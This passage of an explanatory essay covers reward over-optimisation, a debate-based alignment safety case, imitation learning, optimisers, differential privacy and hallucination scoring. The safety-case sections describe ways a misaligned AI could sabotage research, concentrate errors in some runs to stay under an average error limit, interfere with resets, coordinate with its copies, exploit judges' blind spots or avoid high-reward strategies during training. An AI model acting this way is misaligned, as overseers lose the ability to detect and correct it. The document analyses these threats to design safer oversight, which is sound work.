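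Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On school mathematics problems scored by the weakest of four reward models, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model without either method, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism usually had the higher average across the tests, but many differences were not statistically significant, and the reported results for pessimism used the best $\beta$.

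Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this method overly conservative because it penalises all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model scores them wrongly. Their method instead trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the reward model is processing an unfamiliar kind of answer, so the method lowers that answer's score.

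On the same kind of school problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the combined score raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%. On harder reasoning tasks, Best-of-N fell to 1.7%. The combined score reached 11.0% on those tasks, but the familiarity measure alone reached 22.1% because the reward model was so unreliable there.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model itself, while *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes how strongly the system selects for high scores. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests another replacement for DPO's penalty and finds it more robust to over-optimisation than DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

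*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. It reports better true reward in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. This follow-up work shows that researchers have taken up the idea, but not that any large developer trains or runs its main models with χPO or InferenceTimePessimism.

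### What the comparisons measure

All of the preference-based bounds depend on the assumption that people's choices reveal the reward that matters. The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if such preferences are possible, good coverage of the desired policy is no longer enough for any algorithm to succeed.

People's preferences can be consistent and still mistaken. Suppose people choose a confident false answer over an honest "I don't know" 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the false answer's true reward is 0.4 higher. With unlimited comparisons and perfect coverage, training would teach the model to give the false answer, and its regret would be zero. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that every reward-learning method relies on assumptions about ethics and human psychology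 that are unlikely to be exactly right, so it matters how much harm small errors in them do. The theorems on coverage and pessimism do not address mistaken preferences, but proposals such as debate try to improve the judgements that supply the reward.

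## A safety case built on debate and continued training

To deploy an AI system, a developer has to connect results about its training to what it could do in a particular setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for their most capable future systems. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one that includes a regret bound. They call it a sketch because several of its parts depend on research nobody has done, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

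The system in the sketch is somewhat better than people at AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works on it for about 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper that would take a person one or two weeks to produce. The developers then reset the datacentre. Their main worry is that a system with goals of its own might sabotage the research by returning false results.

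Few people could check such a paper quickly, so the developers train the system through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. Suppose the answer is a large change to a company's software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that depends on the version of a library. A human judge then only has to look up the version. The judge's verdict, or a model's prediction of it, determines both debaters' rewards.

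The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the system's answers are wrong.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, $\varepsilon$, while the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

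### Low stakes and the regret bound

The argument for continued training comes from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but the developers keep retraining it on new cases and it adapts before the damage becomes serious. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do irreversible harm before the developers retrain the system.

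Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned system's output. By definition, the value after the actual output at one step equals the value of giving the aligned output at the next. The total loss compared with an aligned system therefore splits into one term per decision:

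$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

Christiano writes $\rho$ for the most that a single decision can cost and $k$ for the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a case. With a perfect training objective, the goal is a regret over $T$ decisions of order

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

This bound is sublinear, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and can lose at most 1 unit on each. Ignoring constants, a delay of 10 decisions gives a bound of 10,000 units, or 0.01 units per decision. A delay of 1,000 decisions gives a bound of a million units, which is the loss if every decision fails.

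The bound is vacuous whenever $k$ is at least $\sqrt{T}$, so frequent retraining is essential. Suppose the agent in the datacentre makes one decision per second and the developers retrain it only between 12-hour runs. The delay $k$ is then 43,200 decisions, and the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has completed 43,200 runs, which takes 59 years at two runs a day. Buhl and colleagues instead plan to debate every action and retrain during the run.

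Christiano does not prove the bound for neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, satisfies it when the loss function is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but a neural network's loss is not convex. He expects a similar result anyway, because any difficulty in training should hold back the aligned system used for comparison as well as the real one. This is a reasonable guess, and he says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it. Still, the safety case appears to rest on a theorem when it actually rests on a heuristic.

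The objective will not be perfect either. If debate rewards wrong answers in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, Buhl and colleagues give the bound as

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

The next table uses $\rho=1$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=1\%$.

| Decisions | Loss from adapting | Loss from the imperfect objective | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
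| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.011 |

The average loss levels off at 1%, and further training does not change it. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can still be unsafe. Even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small steps, AI systems could gradually ruin things if people did not understand the steps.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

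The size of $\varepsilon'$ depends on whether winning debates requires correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an ideal one that explores every argument and counterargument and has a person judge each branch, because they cannot check the system's answers against the truth. They need a proof that a short debate gives almost the same result as the ideal one, and evidence that the ideal debate would give correct answers.

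The main obstacle to the proof is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

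The sketch relied on a then-unpublished protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later presented. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover earns a reward for picking a sub-claim and correctly predicting whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot do this reliably, so an obfuscated argument no longer benefits the prover.

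An honest prover must avoid arguments that fail when a few sub-claims are slightly uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, written $s$ here. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the prover must have mislabelled at least a quarter of the studies it counted as supportive, which gives $s=4$. If the prover instead says that 50 out of 99 studies do, a single mislabelled study could reverse the conclusion, and $s=50$.

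A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of this stability condition. The corrected theorem guarantees that at an approximate equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$. For 95% accuracy with $s=4$ and five levels of sub-claims, the debaters must be within about 2.4 millionths of their best achievable payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof also allows the estimator an amount of computation that grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per level. For 99 studies that factor is about $10^{89}$, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

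Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed several of these limits in October 2026. In their protocol the first debater splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true. The second debater wins at once by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise it draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one. After $d$ levels a person judges the last sub-claim. Whatever the first debater does, a wrong answer is caught with probability at least

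$$s^{-d}$$

With $s=4$ and five levels, this is about 1 in 1,000. About 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a wrong answer with 99% probability. By comparison, checking every branch of an argument with 99 sub-claims per level would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses only human verdicts and assumes nothing about how they relate to one another.

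The earlier theorem covered average performance over many questions, and guaranteed the estimator a winning reply only to a prover whose strategy was already fixed. The new guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Both protocols reject true claims that have only fragile arguments. For example, a proof in which all 20 steps must hold has $s=20$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software. Rejecting true claims makes the system less useful but not less safe. It is unknown how often real research questions have robust arguments. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists experiments on this among questions for which the institute knows of no earlier work.

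Even the ideal debate might not reach the truth. A debater could use a word in different senses in two sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim would not notice. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Good research judgement may also lack a step-by-step defence, because it may come from long experience. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges to be among the hardest problems, because people share biases that a debater can learn to exploit.

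### Learning to debate

A protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium without training ever reaching that equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues call their evidence that training would reach it weak. That evidence is a result showing that equilibria can be computed quickly for small games whose strategies fit in a table. They would also need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model did not avoid high-reward strategies during training, and they do not know how to get one. The guarantee is still missing, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that purpose-built test models can avoid such strategies.

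In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study debaters who must learn how the judge will respond to any argument. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the debaters already know this. Here they learn from one verdict per question and never see the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, where the critic's regret counts only the debates it lost but could have won.

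Against an opponent with an irrefutable argument in every round, any critic loses every time, so a critic that raises only weak objections has the same worst-case number of losses as any other. In one example, such a critic lets the defender settle on a wrong answer, and on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. This suggests training the critic to minimise regret as well as its worst-case number of losses. In another example, however, even regret-minimising opponents get half the answers wrong, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

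Lechner and colleagues' results on unreliable judges bear most directly on $\varepsilon'$. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training. Lechner and colleagues construct a simple problem in which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts on average, in rounds drawn at random beforehand, any pair of debaters makes at least $1.5k$ mistakes on average. For harder problems the number can be of order $kd$, where $d$ is now the number of mistakes that the best debaters would make with a perfect judge. The best general guarantee is $16kd$. With $d=10$ and a judge who is wrong 1% of the time, this bound is 160% of all answers, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and real judges may do much less damage, but the safety case cannot assume that a judge's 1% error rate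 becomes a 1% error rate in the trained system.

Experiments have not settled the matter. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings on debate come from set-ups in which the debaters can read reference material that the judge cannot. A judge of superhuman research may instead have all the material and still not understand it. The main experiments with language models have also used protocols close to the original one from 2018, not the newer ones that the theorems cover.

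### Counting bad actions

If debate training succeeds and the error rate is 1%, the developers still have to show that the datacentre can tolerate that rate. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent makes each error as harmful as it can. They argue that successful sabotage takes at least some number $Z$ of bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. The developers also hold several separate debates about whether a paper is true, and use it only if it passes every one.

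Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and $Z$ is 30. If each action is bad independently with probability 1%, a run contains 10 bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. But a system trying to sabotage research would concentrate its errors in some runs. Over 1,000 runs, a 1% error rate permits 10,000 bad actions, which is enough for 30 in each of 333 runs. The system could therefore sabotage a third of all runs while keeping its average error rate within 1%. Retraining would not correct this if the debates had judged those actions to be good. The calculation needs a limit on errors within each run, which an average over all runs does not provide.

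The low-stakes claim also requires the runs to be isolated from one another, because otherwise bad actions could add up across them. Resetting the datacentre is meant to keep the runs isolated. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, by predicting one another's actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. That evaluation did not take place in the offline datacentre described in the sketch, so it does not refute the low-stakes claim. But it does mean that a developer who relies on isolation has to test it on the actual system, and that a regret bound cannot replace the test.

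Some harm would not count as an error. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, and a misaligned system could keep choosing ones that make later attacks easier. A research paper can also mislead through true statements. Both would pass a debate about whether an answer is correct, so they add nothing to $\varepsilon'$. UK AISI is looking for training methods that prevent a model from choosing among correct solutions to serve a hidden purpose.

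### When one decision is enough

The regret bound allows for traps and includes the full loss from them in $\rho$, because $U_t$ counts everything that follows from a decision. This is more accurate than leaving the loss out, but it makes the bound useless when a single decision can be catastrophic. If one decision can destroy all the value at stake, $\rho$ equals that value, and the bound permits a complete loss after one decision, even with no delay.

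Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings and offer two ideas. One is to use debate to check candidate actions before the system takes any of them. The system could generate many candidates and act only on one that passes. To keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1% over a million decisions, the chance per decision must be below about one in 100 million. If 1% of candidates were catastrophic, the check would have to stop all but about one in a million of those. UK AISI lists this approach as an open problem, along with ways to restrict what a system can do when it still errs.

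They also suggest that the evidence for the first two claims might support more than a low error rate. A method for finding situations in which a model would behave badly could help rule out hidden strategies during training and generate training data that resembles real use. They add that a proof of a low error rate would in practice be some reason to believe that the system is not seriously misaligned, since people may make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious matters. That assumption is plausible for honest errors but may be false for a system that looks for the judges' blind spots, and the low-stakes argument was designed not to depend on it.

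Buhl and colleagues think their sketch is most directly useful before such systems exist. Early systems under tight restrictions might do alignment research in conditions that really are low-stakes, and the results could help make later, more dangerous systems safe.

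## Where theory changed how models are built and tested

Theorems about imitation, optimisation, privacy and guessing have already changed how developers train and test language models. In most of these cases developers adopted the method without its guarantee, but in privacy the guarantee carried over too. By contrast, the debate safety case depends on unfinished research, and pessimistic preference training and certificates for safety judges are still mostly research projects.

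### Correcting an agent where it goes wrong

The simplest way to train an agent is to have it copy an expert. A developer might record a driver's steering over many journeys and train a network to predict it. The network may be very accurate in situations the driver encountered. But if the car drifts towards the kerb, where the driver never went, the network has no examples of how to recover, so it is likely to make more mistakes.

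*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than an expert a learned copy can perform when its mistakes compound. Suppose the copy differs from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over $T$ steps the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, which can then spoil up to $T$ steps, so the extra loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ the bound is 1,000, the same as failing at every step. In a sequence-prediction task the paper cites, a copy with this error rate makes 284 mistakes on average over 1,000 steps, compared with one if mistakes did not compound.

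Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most

$$uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

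where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u=1$ and the same numbers as before, $uT\varepsilon$ is 1 instead of 1,000.

The proof treats each round of training as one step of an online learning problem, where a policy's loss is its error rate in the situations it encounters when it acts. An algorithm with sublinear regret does almost as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight. So if some policy in the class can imitate the expert well in the situations from all rounds, one of the trained policies must do well in the situations it encounters itself.

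The comparison of 1,000 with 1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ in DAgger's bound covers the learner's situations as well as the expert's. A network that errs 0.1% of the time on a good driver's route may err 1% of the time near the kerb, which would raise the bound from 1 to 10. If a wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, the expert cannot recover, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's bound is no better than the bound for copying. Training with DAgger also requires letting an imperfect policy drive to find out where it goes wrong.

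Language models have a similar problem, known as exposure bias. In pretraining they continue text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own text, including any mistakes in it. On-policy distillation, which spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, applies DAgger's remedy by training a "student" model on text it wrote itself. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives exposure bias as the reason for doing this. The student writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model calculates the probability of each token given what the student had written so far. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective as the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers. The most common version estimates this divergence using only the token the student wrote at each step.

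The method is already in commercial use. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 used the method to merge five specialised models into one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists work that uses it to defend models against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

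DAgger's theorem does not cover any of this, because it assumes a convex loss and an expert who gives the right action everywhere. A teacher model learned mostly from sensible text, so its probabilities may be poor guidance after the student makes a strange mistake. The objective also does little to preserve variety. A student that never gives an answer to which the teacher assigns 10% probability incurs a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 nats. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that the objective reduces diversity and makes training unstable where the teacher is uncertain. At those tokens they added the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises missing answers. For a student with four billion parameters, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by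 about 5 percentage points.

### A second look at copying

Later theory weakened the case against plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse copying with the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to pretrain language models. They assume that the expert is deterministic and belongs to the learner's policy class $\Pi$. Given $n$ demonstrations, the extra cost is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

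$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward a run can bring. The older analysis gave a bound of order $RT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. When each step can bring a reward of 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the old bound grows with $T^2$ and the new one with $T$. For 100 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and 99% confidence, the old formula gives about 920 and the new one about 8.

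The older analysis bounds the copy's error rate per step and multiplies it by $T$ to cover a whole run, while Foster and colleagues improve on this by bounding the chance that the copy differs from the expert anywhere in the run. Until the two first differ, the copy is in a situation the expert would have reached, so this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Training with the logarithmic loss makes the chance small, at a rate of about $\ln|\Pi|/n$, and a run in which they differ loses at most $R$. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound remains correct for a copy with a known error rate per step.

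They also prove that no method of consulting the expert during training can beat this rate for every policy class. Consulting the expert can still help in some cases, such as when the learner can visit an informative situation that the expert always avoids.

The result has demanding conditions. If the class does not include the expert, the resulting error can again grow with $RT$. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do when they write, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the bound is vacuous with fewer than about 90 billion demonstrations.

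In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the copy the same architecture as the expert to ensure that it could represent the expert exactly. Regret did not increase with longer runs in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert. A small student model usually cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, so there is still a theoretical case for correcting it on text it generates.

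### Optimisers and a faulty proof

Training adjusts each weight in a network by small steps that lower the loss, and the rule that sets these steps is called an optimiser. AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011, came directly from a regret bound. Consider a single weight that can vary over a range of width $D$, and let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss at step $t$. If the losses are convex, steps of a fixed size $\eta$ give a regret of at most

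$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t} g_t^2$$

The best step size is $\eta = D/\sqrt{\sum_t g_t^2}$. Nobody knows that sum in advance, so AdaGrad uses the sum so far, which worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor.

Each weight has its own sum, so each has its own step size. Suppose a spam filter has one weight per word, and the slope is 1 whenever the word appears. In a million emails, "the" appears every time and a drug's name appears 100 times. By the end, the step size is $D/1{,}000$ for "the" and $D/10$ for the drug. If the drug's weight had also moved in steps of $D/1{,}000$, its 100 appearances could have shifted it by at most a tenth of its range.

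AdaGrad's step sizes can only shrink, because the sum of past squared slopes that scales them down never falls. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, replaces the sum with a moving average of recent squared slopes, so the step sizes can grow again. It also averages the slopes themselves. Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam's regret on convex problems is of order $\sqrt{T}$, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) that the proof was wrong.

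A simple example shows how Adam can fail. Let a weight $w$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss cycle through $3w$, $-w$ and $-w$. The three add up to $w$, so the best choice is −1. Suppose Adam averages only the squared slopes, with the latest one making up 90% of the average. It then divides the large slope by a large average and the small slopes by small ones. In each cycle, it moves $w$ down by 1.05 times the learning rate, then up by 0.76 and 0.97 times. The weight climbs to +1, the worst possible value, and the regret over a million steps is about 667,000. AdaGrad divides all three slopes by nearly the same number, so it moves towards −1.

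Reddi and his co-authors proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that prevents the step sizes from growing. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof, which treated settings that differ from step to step as if they were equal. They supplied a new proof, but Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad despite having weaker guarantees, as *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) notes.

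Developers lost little by ignoring the theorem. It assumed a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so even a correct proof would not have covered their models. Developers can also see within hours whether an optimiser is lowering the loss, and restart from a saved copy if it is not. Regret analysis helped by suggesting a good rule for step sizes, which experiments could then confirm. This approach works for properties that developers can easily test. An error in a proof about catastrophic failures would be far more dangerous, because a developer might not discover it until a failure occurred.

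### Privacy from added noise

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, including people's private details. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of the training data can affect the finished model. A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and any set $S$ of possible models,

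$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, not an error rate, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The designer chooses the unit of data to protect, such as one document or everything one person wrote.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it with differential privacy from start to finish, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The privacy guarantee, with $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

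Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a particular sequence was in the training data, and accepts a 1% chance of concluding that it was when it wasn't. If the sequence was there, the attacker can detect it at most 7.4% of the time, since $e^2$ is about 7.4. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented.

The standard training method is called DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

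1. Draw a random batch of sequences and compute the gradient for each one separately. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight.
2. Shrink every gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The limit ensures that one sequence can shift the total by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size. The designer then adds up the privacy lost over all the steps. Random batches reduce that loss because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given sequence.

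Training with noise takes more compute because it requires very large batches. With $\sigma = C = 1$ and a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 31,600. The gradients from 1,000 sequences can add up to a length of at most 1,000, so the noise would be much larger than their sum. With 500,000 sequences per batch, the noise is only about 6% of the gradients' largest possible sum.

Even with large batches, the model is worse than one trained without noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual claims in each model's text were correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without noise, averaged 52%, and the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, averaged 28%. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 1B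 scored 50.4%. The two Google models also differ in their training data, so the noise may not explain the whole gap between them.

The differential privacy guarantee survives deployment because it requires no assumptions about how the data arose or how people will use the model. It relies on random numbers that the designer generates, whereas a PAC bound requires the training and test cases to come from the same distribution. The data may be biased, repetitive or chosen by an adversary, and the attacker may have unlimited computing power and know every other sequence in the dataset. No later use of the released weights can weaken the guarantee for the original training data. The guarantee does depend on the training program, which must shrink the gradients correctly, draw batches as the calculation assumes and use unpredictable noise. Google can check all of this before release.

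But the guarantee weakens when the same information appears in several sequences. If someone's phone number appears in three, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that number is 6. Since $e^6$ is about 400, the bound on the success rate of an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms is then over 100%, so it provides no protection. A blogger may have written hundreds of sequences. The guarantee also allows the model to learn general patterns. If a drug treats only one disease, the model can infer the diagnosis of anyone who mentions taking it, whether or not their records were in the training data.

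A company that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its customers' emails without adding noise gives those emails no protection. The VaultGemma report also warns that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data exposed and can create "a false sense of security".

Guarantees like differential privacy are hard to give for other harms. Differential privacy compares how an algorithm behaves on two datasets, so the designer controls everything in the definition. But whether an email deceives its reader depends partly on the reader, whom the designer does not control.

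### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation begins with a lower bound on the errors of a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained.

A model that generated only true statements could also be used to classify statements as true or false, because it would give the true ones higher probabilities. So where nothing in the training data distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model must generate some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them, if half the statements to classify are true and half are random falsehoods.

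Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. Alan Turing showed that the share of items appearing only once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern a person whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of the next statements will concern people who have not come up before. The model can memorise the birthdays that appeared once, but for new people it has to guess among 365 dates.

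In the precise theorem, $K$ is the number of plausible wrong answers and $c$ measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in the text. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - c$$

With $s=20\%$, $K=364$, $c=0$ and 100 million training statements, the error rate is at least 18%. With a million statements the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is vacuous. The bound is nearly tight for large $N$, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is about $s$.

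The theorem allows for models that do not hallucinate. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its probabilities do not match the text, so $c$ is large. Pretraining pushes $c$ towards zero, and later training can raise it again. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that only base models must hallucinate.

The theorem also does little to define what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a correct new theorem. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but assumes the training data contain no errors.

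### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Models keep guessing after further training, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

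$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and 75% means a penalty of 3.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show each model's score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
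|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini wins on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

In April 2026 *Nature* published a version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four models that were then among the strongest. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer judging models by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, withholding inconsistent answers raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. Without this precaution, all four models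 scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Applying the penalty matters more here than announcing it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the prompt, the precaution again raised all four scores. Announcing the penalty lets them test whether a model adjusts its caution to the stakes, but they concede that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

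Penalizing wrong answers can discourage a model from answering when its confidence is below 75%, but it does not help the model identify which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated model often cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the paper's simulation, a model that answers every question gets 75% right and 25% wrong. By the simulation's formulas, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce wrong ones to 5% of questions would leave only about 35% of questions answered correctly.

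It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not run experiments to separate their effects.

Benchmarks have partly adopted the reform. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Its paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues on how current tests reward guessing. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test in spring 2026, at 57%, but ranked third once wrong answers were penalized.

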